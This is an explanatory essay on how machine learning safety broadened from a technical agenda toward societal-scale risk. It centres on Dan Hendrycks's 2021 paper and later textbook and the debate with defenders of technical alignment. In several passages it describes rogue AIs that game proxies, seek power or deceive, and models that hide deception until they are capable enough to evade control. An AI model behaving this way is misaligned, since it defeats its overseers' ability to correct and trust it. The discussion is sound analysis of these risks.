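# Why machine learning safety was broadened toward societal-scale risk, and how the broadening was received

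## From a technical research agenda to a textbook on safety, ethics and society

Machine learning (ML) safety is research on making machine learning systems safe. These systems are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The field began within computer science, with questions such as why a model fails on unusual inputs, how its operators could notice in time, and how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend (known as technical alignment). In the early 2020s, part of the field broadened to study societal-scale risk, the risk of severe harm to a whole society or to humanity. This work drew heavily on engineering, economics, moral philosophy and political science.

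Dan Hendrycks's work shows the change clearly. He has a doctorate in machine learning from the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In 2021 he and three co-authors, Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, set out an agenda of four technical problems. Three years later he published a textbook of nearly 500 pages, in which those four problems fill one of eight chapters.

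### The agenda of 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined ML safety research as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are risks of rare but extreme events. This definition limited the field to machine learning research and gave priority to severe and distant harms. Hendrycks later dropped the limit on method but largely kept the priority on those harms.

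The four problem areas were these:

- **Robustness:** building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swans", extreme events outside all prior experience.
- **Monitoring:** detecting malicious use, keeping watch on a model's predictions and finding abilities in it that nobody expected.
- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
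- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning to reduce hazards in the setting where people deploy AI.

A wet floor illustrates the four research areas. Alignment is like making the floor less slippery to begin with, and systemic safety is like drying it with a fan. Monitoring is like heeding the warning sign, and robustness is like a young adult's ability to withstand a fall better than an elderly person can.

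Systemic safety brought society into the agenda only to a small extent. Hendrycks and colleagues included just two research problems in it. The first was machine learning for cyber defence, with models that detect intruders, find weaknesses in code and eventually patch them. The second was machine learning for decision-makers, which covered systems that forecast geopolitical, epidemiological or industrial events months or years ahead, and advisory systems that raise questions political leaders and military command centres might otherwise miss. The motivation for this second problem was political. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, yet misunderstanding and political turmoil made them especially unsafe during the Cold War. They proposed a technical remedy for the same danger in AI, a better forecasting tool.

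The 2021 agenda acknowledged that its technical approach was partial. It called policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment" and granted that techno-solutionism (the habit of meeting social problems with technical fixes) has its limits. It kept to machine learning because its expected readers were mostly machine learning researchers. It declared strong support for the neighbouring fields of AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but left them out "for purposes of scope". It still presented itself as an advance on its best-known predecessor, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), because it added systemic safety, which had no counterpart there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) nevertheless lists the agenda among work on the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system, a description that suits three of its four areas but fits systemic safety less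 well.

The introduction had already given reasons for going further. Hendrycks and colleagues named three sources of hazard: starting safety research too late, the unfamiliar complexity of machine learning systems, and competitive pressure. They illustrated the third with the Boeing 737 MAX. According to them, Boeing accepted unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They also did not expect regulators to compensate for competitive pressure, since robust rules tend to arrive only after a catastrophe, and lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can delay them.

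The 2021 paper thus described the problem as partly social but proposed almost entirely technical solutions. It argued that a strong research community would make safe systems cheaper to build, so companies would have less reason to take shortcuts and regulators could demand more. That argument is reasonable, but it does not address the competition itself. The same imbalance appears in an appendix, which lists the kinds of risk that each of twelve research problems would directly reduce. Five are marked as directly reducing near-term risks to institutions and society, and none of those five is in robustness or monitoring.

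### The textbook

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) came between the paper and the book. It kept the four areas but borrowed from safety engineering the view that safety emerges from a whole sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and use it. Hendrycks took a similar approach in a course he taught before the book appeared. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of that course, describes a unit on risk analysis that covered common accident models and related the components of risk to the four areas.

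Hendrycks built a whole book, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, around this borrowing. It went online in 2024 with a free course, and the print edition is dated 2025. The Center for AI Safety described AI safety as "more than just a machine learning problem" in its launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). In the book's preface, Hendrycks similarly promised to move "beyond the confines of machine learning". He wrote that most people think about AI risk through models they have never spelled out, and he wanted to replace these with explicit, time-tested ones from engineering, economics, biology, complex systems and philosophy.

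The book has three parts. The table gives approximate chapter lengths and, for comparison, what the 2021 agenda did with the same matter.

| Part | Chapter | Pages | In the 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | Some of it, as motivation |
| | 2. AI Fundamentals | 63 | Assumed knowledge |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | The agenda itself |
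| | 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | A few borrowed ideas |
| | 5. Complex Systems | 41 | Passing remarks |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | Partly under alignment |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | A named hazard, with no research problem of its own |
| | 8. Governance | 49 | Outside the scope |

All four areas of 2021 survive by name as sections of the third chapter, which takes up about an eighth of the book. The longest chapter is the one on collective action problems, where Hendrycks uses game theory to explain how companies, states or AI systems can each act sensibly and still reach an outcome that none of them wants. (Page counts say only so much here. Game theory takes a lot of room to teach from scratch, and a long chapter need not mark a high priority.)

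The textbook also rearranged topics from the agenda. Proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a proxy for the goal but misses the goal itself, was an alignment problem in 2021 and is now under robustness. The question of which values an AI system should have moved to the sixth chapter, and Black Swans moved mostly to the fourth. Systemic safety shrank to under three pages but now covers pandemics and misinformation as well as cyber-attacks. Hendrycks added that better ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light and stocks of protective equipment could be more valuable than AI tools, which is advice outside the scope of a machine learning research agenda.

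The first chapter sorts catastrophic risks into four categories by their cause:

- **Malicious use**, an intentional cause: people use AI to do large-scale harm, for instance by engineering a pathogen.
- **AI race**, an environmental or structural cause: competition drives companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organisational risks**, an accidental cause: accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
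- **Rogue AIs**, an internal cause: people fail to control a technology more intelligent than they are, because it games its proxies, drifts from its goals, seeks power or deceives.

Hendrycks matched the four categories, loosely by his own account, to the chapters on governance, collective action problems, safety engineering and single-agent safety, in that order. Rogue AIs, the category that technical alignment most directly addresses, are the only one covered mainly in the single-agent safety chapter, which continues the 2021 agenda. Treating the other three categories as causes of disaster is a large change, and it explains the chapters on bargaining, corporate law and accident models better than a general wish to be interdisciplinary does.

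The range of harms changed much less. In the preface, Hendrycks listed harmful malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage as present harms that others already address well. He said the book would concentrate on serious, large-scale and sometimes irreversible new risks from advanced systems. This focus is close to the 2021 definition's emphasis on the long term and the long tail. Of the four neighbouring fields that the earlier paper left out, policy now has a chapter, ethics has a chapter and appears in the title, fairness has a section of about eleven pages, and privacy has no section of its own.

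The section on fairness is an exception to the rule about present harms. Hendrycks discusses COMPAS, software that more than 100 American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it disproportionately rated African-American defendants as higher risks than white defendants with nearly identical records. Hendrycks also explains why two reasonable mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict in such a case. But the section is part of a chapter about giving AI systems beneficial goals, and he uses COMPAS mainly to show how hard such goals are to specify. The first chapter, with its four categories, is entirely about catastrophe. Overall, the book broadened the methods of ML safety and the causes it considers far more than the harms it considers.

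### Accidents, misuse and structure

The word "structural" in the second category has a history outside machine learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced it to the discussion of AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Both worked on AI governance. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and Allan Dafoe directed a research centre at Oxford. At the time, analysts mostly divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

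Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the ideas of misuse and accident focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. A structural risk arises earlier, from the way AI changes the incentives and relations between actors, and there may be no single accident or misuse to blame. Their test is to ask whether the danger would drop if one person or organisation behaved better. It usually would for misuse and accidents, but a structural risk would stay about the same because others face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

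Their historical example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, they did harm while working as their builders intended.

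Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and the structures around it affect each other. AI can alter these structures. For example, if it helped one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if neither had put AI in charge of a weapon. Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that social scientists and historians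 should join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI risk.

As the Uber case suggests, the categories overlap. Many accidents look structural once someone asks why the engineers were in a hurry. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accepts that structural risk overlaps with the other two categories. The Boeing crashes can be classed as either accidental or structural. Hendrycks and colleagues used them to illustrate competitive pressure. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called them accidents for which people rightly or wrongly blame Boeing. He preferred to keep "structural" for cases where no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. It is probably safest to ask about structural causes for any harm, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description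 of structure as a "perspective".

Researchers can also accept the idea without supporting a wider research field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and defines them much as the 2019 test did. But it leaves them out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. Dafoe was a co-author. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) applies the same four headings to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, and describes their structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. That judgement is about the effects of agents replacing human operators on a large scale,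 and doesn't cover cases like Uber's, where commercial pressure acted on the people building the system.

Hendrycks's "AI race" is narrower than structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe originally described it. They also included monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, which are much closer to the present harms that Hendrycks left to others.

Many critics of the widening write about the trend in the field rather than this textbook. Supporters of the widening hold that safety belongs to whole sociotechnical systems, so researchers who study only models will overlook many of the causes of disaster. Defenders of technical alignment reply that getting very capable systems to pursue the intended goals is still an unsolved problem, and that a wider meaning of "safety" draws effort away from it. Scholars in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and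 power in AI, and their allies in the social sciences complain that the safety field now studies society but overlooks much of the harm that AI already does to people.

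## The case for widening: safety belongs to whole systems, not single models

Hendrycks had argued for the wider view before the textbook appeared. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside, who also helped create his course, published a series of forum posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They argued that researchers should keep the habits that serve machine learning well, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems with measurable results. Researchers should also avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and should consider the whole sociotechnical system, including incentives, rules and attitudes to safety in the organisations that build AI. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted this approach to complement existing safety research.

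They objected to how often AI safety researchers ask how a project directly reduces the risk of catastrophe. They thought the question well-intentioned but believed that it filters out projects whose benefits are indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same point in a supplement to the posts, calling it "simplistic" to require that all work show a direct reduction in risk, because safety is an emergent property of a sociotechnical system. An emergent property arises from the way the parts of a system interact, and no single part has it. A traffic jam, for example, is a property of a road full of cars and can't be found by inspecting each car.

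On this view, whether an AI system causes a disaster depends on both the model and what surrounds it. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked, for instance, whether a safety team exists and has enough computing power, how much safety features cost, and whether operators have heard so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. They particularly emphasized safety culture, the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who create a system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work they relied on, considers it the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents.

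Their example of useful indirect work was anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. It helps operators notice new hazards and can trigger an automatic stop when a model encounters an unfamiliar situation, though it's hard to name one specific disaster it would prevent. Better detectors also raise fewer false alarms and make safety features cheaper, so later designers are more likely to include those features.

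Relaxing the demand for a direct link is risky, since almost any research has some indirect benefit that its authors can point to. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that loosely connected work can drift away from its purpose, especially when the people doing it never cared much about catastrophe, and they wanted researchers and funders who did care to keep it relevant. That is a fairly weak safeguard, because it relies on the judgement of a particular group instead of a test that anyone can apply.

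Hendrycks and Mazeika also sorted the risks from AI by scope:

- **AI system risks** concern whether a single AI system can operate safely. Examples are unusual inputs, adversaries and abilities that nobody expected.
- **Operational risks** concern whether an organisation can run the system safely. Examples are model theft, a poor safety culture and operators worn out by false alarms.
- **Institutional and societal risks** concern whether governments, other powerful institutions and the world as a whole act prudently. Examples are an AI arms race and incentives to build AI weapons.

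Technical alignment mainly addresses AI system risks. If the other two kinds are large, even excellent work on models will leave much of the danger in place. Most of Hendrycks's evidence that they are large came from past accidents with other technologies.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Hendrycks set out this evidence in the textbook's chapter on safety engineering, beginning with three traditional tools. In the Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A bow tie diagram has the accident in the middle, preventive measures on the left and measures that limit the damage on the right. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it.

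He found these tools useful up to a point. For example, he imagined three defences for an AI system: training it to refuse harmful requests, giving it an artificial conscience, and having other AI systems watch it. If each stops 90% of the harm that reaches it, only one harmful case in a thousand gets through all three. (This assumes that the defences fail independently. A trick that defeats the refusal training might well defeat the conscience too.)

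But all three tools treat an accident as the end of a chain of events that starts with a broken component or a human mistake. Hendrycks reported that safety engineers now largely consider this view too simple for complex systems, and he gave three reasons: accidents can happen without any failure, causes can run in loops, and indirect causes can matter more than direct ones.

The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched and lost in 1999, is his example of an accident without failure. It had reverse thrusters to slow its descent, and sensors in its legs to detect the landing so that the software could turn the thrusters off. When the legs unfolded shortly before landing, the movement set off the sensors. The software responded as it would to a real landing and turned the thrusters off while the craft was still above the surface, so it crashed. This is the most probable explanation, but investigators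 had no data from the descent to confirm it.

Each part of the lander did what its designers had intended. The defect was in how they had combined the legs and the software, although one could fault the software for not disregarding a signal that came so early. A test of either part alone could easily have missed the defect.

The lander crash is weaker evidence for studying society because all the parts that interacted were machines. It shows only that engineers should examine the whole spacecraft. Hendrycks needed other examples to show the role of people, and he pointed out that normally careful operators may become less careful if they believe a machine has taken over part of the job. The 2018 Uber crash would also have been a better example here, since commercial pressure on the engineers was part of the cause.

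His example of causes that run in loops is an AI system that ranks advertisements. The system learns which advertisements are relevant by counting clicks, but people click more on whatever is at the top of the list. If the system underestimates the effect of position, it may keep a poor advertisement at the top because of the clicks it gets there. If it overestimates the effect, the top advertisement always seems to do worse than expected, and the system keeps shuffling the list. In both cases the system's past decisions shape the data it learns from, so an investigator will not find a single event that started the problem.

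This is a good argument against looking for a single root cause, but Hendrycks and Woodside went further in 2022, arguing that analysing a complex system part by part is not enough. A reader of their posts replied that scientists do break such systems into parts successfully, with the right mathematics. Models of epidemics, for instance, describe infection and recovery separately, then calculate over many steps how they affect each other. A similar approach would probably work for the ranking system. A statistician who knew about the effect of position could measure it by showing some advertisements in random order.

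The argument moves furthest from the model when it considers indirect causes of accidents. Hendrycks imagined an event planner whose guests keep spilling drinks. The planner could ask the guests who spilled theirs last time to be more careful. Booking a larger venue or inviting fewer people would probably work better, because crowding makes spills likely whoever is holding the glass. Safety engineers would say that the warning addresses the "sharp end" of the system, where the accident happens, while the larger venue addresses the "blunt end", the general conditions behind it.

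For AI, he suggested that limiting the use of autonomous weapons might do more good than adding safeguards against losing control of them. He also named blunt-end conditions that affect any organisation working with dangerous technology, including regulation, public concern, the cost of safety measures, safety culture and competitive pressure.

The same list includes technosolutionism, which Hendrycks wrote "should be discouraged", although he co-wrote the largely technical 2021 agenda. He worried that an organisation relying on a technical fix may neglect the system around it, including how people will change their behaviour once the fix is in place. His example was a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles high into the atmosphere. This might reverse the warming but disturb the atmosphere in other ways, so he preferred measures with fewer unknown effects, such as preserving forests.

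The main difficulty with blunt-end interventions is showing that they work. An event planner can count spilled drinks before and after moving to a larger venue, and doctors have statistics on diet and disease, but nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that no one could run a controlled trial on the conditions that lead to such catastrophes. They proposed relying on conditions that have mattered for safety in similar settings. This is reasonable, but it means most of the evidence is by analogy.

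### The arithmetic of risk

The wideners also made their argument with an equation. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it in this form:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

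Hendrycks and Mazeika matched the four research areas of the 2021 agenda to the parts of this equation. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry found the same matching in Hendrycks's course and doubted much of it.

| Research area | What it reduces, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika | The engineer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Vulnerability makes the consequences worse, and it is unclear how robustness helps with that |
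| Monitoring | Exposure | Uncovering a hidden hazard is different from keeping away from it |
| Alignment | Hazard | This makes sense if the hazard is a model that has learned the wrong goal |
| Systemic safety | All three | It helps overall, but it doesn't seem to be a barrier of its own |

Woodside, commenting on a draft of the review, answered that some systemic safety work is a barrier, such as work that stops attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. He added that anomaly detection can recognise a dangerous situation and stop people from using an AI system in it, which does reduce exposure. The engineer's doubt about robustness is harder to answer. In the chemical example, the workers are vulnerable, whereas robustness research makes the AI system tougher and benefits people only if they depend on that system. The matching is best taken as a reminder that there are several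 ways to reduce a risk.

In the textbook, Hendrycks split hazard into probability and severity, which gives four factors:

Risk = the sum, over every hazardous event *h*, of P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

P(*h*) is the probability that the hazard leads to an accident when someone is exposed to it. For a virus, this probability depends on how infectious the virus is, and severity depends on how bad the symptoms are. Exposure is how much contact a person has with the virus, and vulnerability depends on the person's immune system and vaccinations.

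Suppose an AI model sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. Its developer applies a model fix (a change to that model alone, such as further training or a filter), which cuts the probability of dangerous advice tenfold. The model now has a good reputation, so hospitals and pharmacies adopt it, and exposure rises twentyfold. If severity and vulnerability stay the same, the total expected harm is 1/10 × 20 = 2 times what it was. A developer who tests only the model will still report a tenfold improvement.

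The fix was still worth making, because without it the same growth in use would have multiplied the risk by twenty. The extra use presumably also brings benefits, which the equation leaves out. But the example shows that nobody can work out the total risk from a model's safety test without also knowing how widely people will use the model and for what.

Hendrycks offered the equation as an illustration, not as exact mathematics, to show that the risk rises and falls with each factor. In practice the factors often affect one another, as they do here, where the fix attracted the new users.

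Doubling the expected harm also does not necessarily double the chance of at least one disaster. Suppose the model made one dangerous error in 1,000 uses, and people used it 1,000 times. After the fix, it makes one in 10,000, and people use it 20,000 times. The expected number of errors doubles from one to two, but the chance of at least one error rises only from about 63% to about 86%. The expected number is usually the better guide when society can absorb the harm, but if nobody would survive a single error, only the chance of at least one matters.

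The equation also gives only partial support to the case for widening, because it shows that every factor matters but not which is easiest to change. If any factor is zero, the risk from that hazard is zero, however large the others are. Someone who thinks alignment research could bring the probability of an AI takeover close to zero can therefore use the same equation to argue for putting most of the effort there.

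Both versions of the equation have an extension that accounts for recovery. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided the risk by the "ability to cope", the capacity to recover from an accident. If people permanently lost control of a very powerful AI system, this ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. An infinite risk conveys how serious the danger is, but it makes the equation useless for comparing safety measures, because the risk would still be infinite after a measure halved it.

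A measure called "nines of reliability" works better for such cases. If *p* is the probability that a system works safely, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 99% gives two nines and 99.99% gives four. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. Under the simplifying assumption that catastrophes occur randomly at a constant rate, it also makes a civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer. Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that extra reliability remains valuable for existential risks, which "cannot be tolerated even once". For ordinary risks, some level of reliability is often good enough.

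### Reducing risk instead of solving alignment

This way of thinking explains why Hendrycks, in the textbook, preferred "making AI safer" or "reducing risk" to "solving the alignment problem", the phrase some AI safety researchers use. He thought that "solving" suggests a perfect solution that would bring the risk to zero, which he considered probably impossible. He also thought the search for one might distract people from practical measures that would greatly reduce the risk. In the rest of AI research, he pointed out, people talk about improving capabilities, not about "solving the intelligence problem".

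His alternative goal was to make catastrophic risks negligible, for example by reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe to below 0.01% per century. This is ambitious, since at a constant risk of 0.01% per century, the average wait for such a catastrophe would be about a million years.

The difference is therefore partly verbal, since a researcher who wants to "solve" alignment might be happy with a chance of failure that small. The more substantial disagreement is about how many problems there are. The engineer's review described Hendrycks's course as a way to buy time until someone solves "the hard problem". Woodside replied that the course's creators disagreed with this framing because they saw many hard problems that people would have to work on step by step.

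Hendrycks supported this with a distinction between puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A puzzle, such as a sudoku, has one correct answer, and the solver starts with all the necessary information. An ordinary problem, such as a faulty car, may need investigation and have several possible fixes, but it is clear when the car works again. A wicked problem, such as climate change or inequality, has no single explanation or solution, and proposed solutions are better or worse, not right or wrong. Each wicked problem is unique, attempts to improve it may have harmful side effects, and it may never be clear that the work is finished.

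He argued that AI safety is a wicked problem because AI systems and the societies that use them are both complex systems, and that it would therefore need continuing effort, as public health does. This seems right for the field as a whole, where people disagree even about which outcomes would be good, but it doesn't mean that every part of the field is wicked. Engineers could have corrected the probable fault in the Mars Polar Lander, for example, with a small software change once they understood it. Defenders of technical alignment could similarly argue that their subject isn't wicked, and it may be an ordinary problem, though a very difficult one.

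Hendrycks's warnings about side effects apply to governance as well as to technical measures. In 2012 a government department in Northern Ireland began to subsidise businesses that used renewable heating. The subsidy was slightly higher than the price of the wood pellets, so businesses could make money by wasting heat, and there were reports of people heating empty buildings. Hendrycks used this case to show that complex systems often respond to interventions in ways nobody intended. A badly designed law on AI could fail in the same way.

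### The same conclusion without systems theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who had often criticised exaggerated claims about AI, reached a conclusion similar to that of the advocates of widening, but their argument was mainly about misuse rather than accidents. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

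Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. But the text of such an email can be ordinary, such as a reminder about an urgent deadline with a link to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing.

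They therefore wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the email. The company that runs a model can also review an account's history, since hundreds of requests together may reveal a purpose that no single request does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They saw little point in asking whether someone could misuse a model, since in their view the answer is always yes. They wanted testers to find out what new things attackers can do with the latest models, so that others have time to prepare defences. They recommended outside testers, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers that it cannot remove by changing the model.

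The argument depends on how much of the work one model does. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the fake web page has much more evidence of a crime than a chatbot that only writes the email. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several models so that none has all the evidence. But dividing the work would make the crime slower and more difficult, so a model that refuses obviously criminal projects has some value even if it cannot stop every one.

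Narayanan and Kapoor accepted several limits to their argument. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they thought it important to train models to refuse requests for it. They did not consider red teaming or alignment useless. They believed their argument also applied, though less strongly, to many accidents and to systems that exploit flaws in their goals.

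The argument that safety belongs to whole systems is weakest for the case that most worries alignment researchers, a capable model that deceives the people in charge of it. The surroundings still matter, because a deceptive model can do less harm without access to money or computer networks. But the model would carry its tendency to deceive into every new setting, and in that respect the tendency is much more like a property of the model.

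Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting. The difficult part is choosing the right level for each danger, and blanket statements in either direction do not help. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for exceptions, the two sides differ mainly in emphasis.

One practical reason to keep some safety work on models is that some dangers go beyond any specific use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares traditional safety engineering with safety work on the most advanced AI. Engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on large language models is often "upstream", because it examines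 more general dangers, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer cannot foresee. Assessing each one would be ideal but is hardly possible before release, so the developer has to test for some dangers in the model itself. Advocates of widening can accept this, but they argue that such tests leave out a large part of the risk, including harm from models that work as intended.

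### Does the theory apply to very capable AI?

Most of the examples so far involve technology less intelligent than the people in charge of it. One reader of the Pragmatic AI Safety posts asked why lessons from such systems should apply to an AI more intelligent than any human. The reader argued that systems theory developed around systems that humans had built for other humans, and that it relies on control from above, as when governments regulate companies and companies direct their engineers. The reader doubted that such control could work if the AI at the bottom were more capable than everyone above it.

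Supporters of widening can partly answer this. Systems theory also covers things that nobody designed, such as ecosystems and weather. Hendrycks warned against copying safety rules from rockets or power plants, and looked for principles that hold across many complex systems. Control from above also doesn't always require greater intelligence. Regulators usually know less about a reactor than the engineers who run it, but they can still inspect it, set limits and shut it down. Systems theory also clearly applies to the people and organisations that will decide how to train a future AI system, whom to trust with it and whether to wait before releasing it, however intelligent the system is.

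But the engineers at a reactor are human. They mostly share the regulators' wish to avoid an accident, and they have careers to lose. An AI system with different goals might work against the controls, which brings the problem back to technical alignment.

Another weakness appears in Hendrycks's discussion of safe organisations, which draws on research into "high reliability organisations" that run dangerous technology with few accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. People in these organisations report near misses, avoid simple explanations and let junior staff raise the alarm. Hendrycks recommended the same habits to AI developers, but also reported the criticism that the theory rests on a small number of unusual cases. AI developers also lack the nearly complete knowledge of their technology that operators in these organisations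 usually have, and they have not had decades of working with technology that changes little in which to learn from their mistakes.

A rival school, normal accident theory, holds that accidents are inevitable in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Extra safeguards may even make matters worse by adding complexity. Hendrycks considered the dispute between the two schools unsettled. If normal accident theory is right and advanced AI is such a system, better management would make accidents rarer but could not rule them out.

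That would be tolerable if people could learn from each accident. The same reader of the posts objected that they might not be able to with AI, because the first serious failure of a very capable system could leave humanity permanently disempowered. The engineer had similarly written that there is nothing meaningful to put on the right-hand side of the bow tie diagram for an existential risk, because nobody recovers from one.

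This objection points to a tension in the case for widening. Hendrycks described AI safety as a wicked problem that people can tackle only with some trial and error, but he and Mazeika also wrote that an existential catastrophe is an error that must not happen even once.

His solution was to do the trial and error early, on weaker systems. He thought developers were more likely to arrive at a large, safe AI system by cautiously enlarging small, safe ones than by making a single leap. For instance, a developer could train each new model with three times as much computing power as the last, rather than ten times, and release it to a few users before everyone else. Supporters of widening can add that the lack of a second chance is no reason to neglect the blunt end. If people must succeed at the first attempt, it matters a great deal whether the organisation making it is careful, well informed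 and free to take its time.

How well this answers the objection depends on whether warning signs appear before a system becomes dangerous. If models become deceptive gradually as they grow, developers can learn what works by practising on weaker ones. But Hendrycks warned that a safe system may stop being safe when developers scale it up, and that an AI system might not try to deceive anyone until it was sophisticated enough to succeed. In that case, developers would see nothing wrong when they tested smaller systems, and even a careful organisation could release a dangerous model.

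## The case for keeping technical alignment at the centre

People who want to keep technical alignment at the centre of the field argue that being careful does an organisation little good if it cannot find out what its model's goals are. Much of their case appears in two posts from 2022, one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on alignment for many years, and the other by Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center.

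Soares was judging other people's plans for making AI safe, and Christiano was worried about how the public would come to understand the word "alignment". Both were writing two years before Hendrycks's textbook appeared, so neither was responding to it. Their posts give three arguments against widening, some of which are much stronger objections to the book than others.

### Alignment as the bottleneck

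In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares described a problem he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point extend far beyond the tasks it was trained on, but that the good behaviour it had learned would not. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but once humans were clever enough, they invented birth control.

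Soares illustrated the difficulty with an AI system whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple concept: carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. A developer could train the system to make diamond in many settings, but Soares thought nobody knew how to ensure that it would still pursue that goal after its abilities increased sharply. Honesty would be a harder goal to give it, because honesty depends on what people believe and what counts as manipulating them. Soares wrote elsewhere that working out how to give such a system a chosen goal looked harder to him than working out which goal to choose.

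The bottleneck argument needs four premises:

1. Some future AI systems will be so capable that people cannot contain or correct them from outside.
2. Nobody knows how to set the goals of such a system reliably, or how to check them.
3. Institutions can decide who builds a system and what instructions it receives, but this does little good if the system pursues something else.
4. Institutions will not manage to stop everyone from building such a system for as long as the second premise stays true.

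Without the fourth premise, the argument shows only that no institution can safely direct an unaligned system. An institution could still keep people safe by preventing anyone from building one.

Soares defended the fourth premise in an imaginary conversation with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, though he warned that the people he imagined might be unfair versions of the real ones. The imaginary Critch first suggested persuading the leading AI teams to take the problem seriously and not to race. Soares answered that the chance for this had passed in late 2015. He added that even if the teams agreed, they would have to use their alliance to end the danger before an outsider built an unsafe system, and their leaders would have to be able to tell good plans from bad ones.

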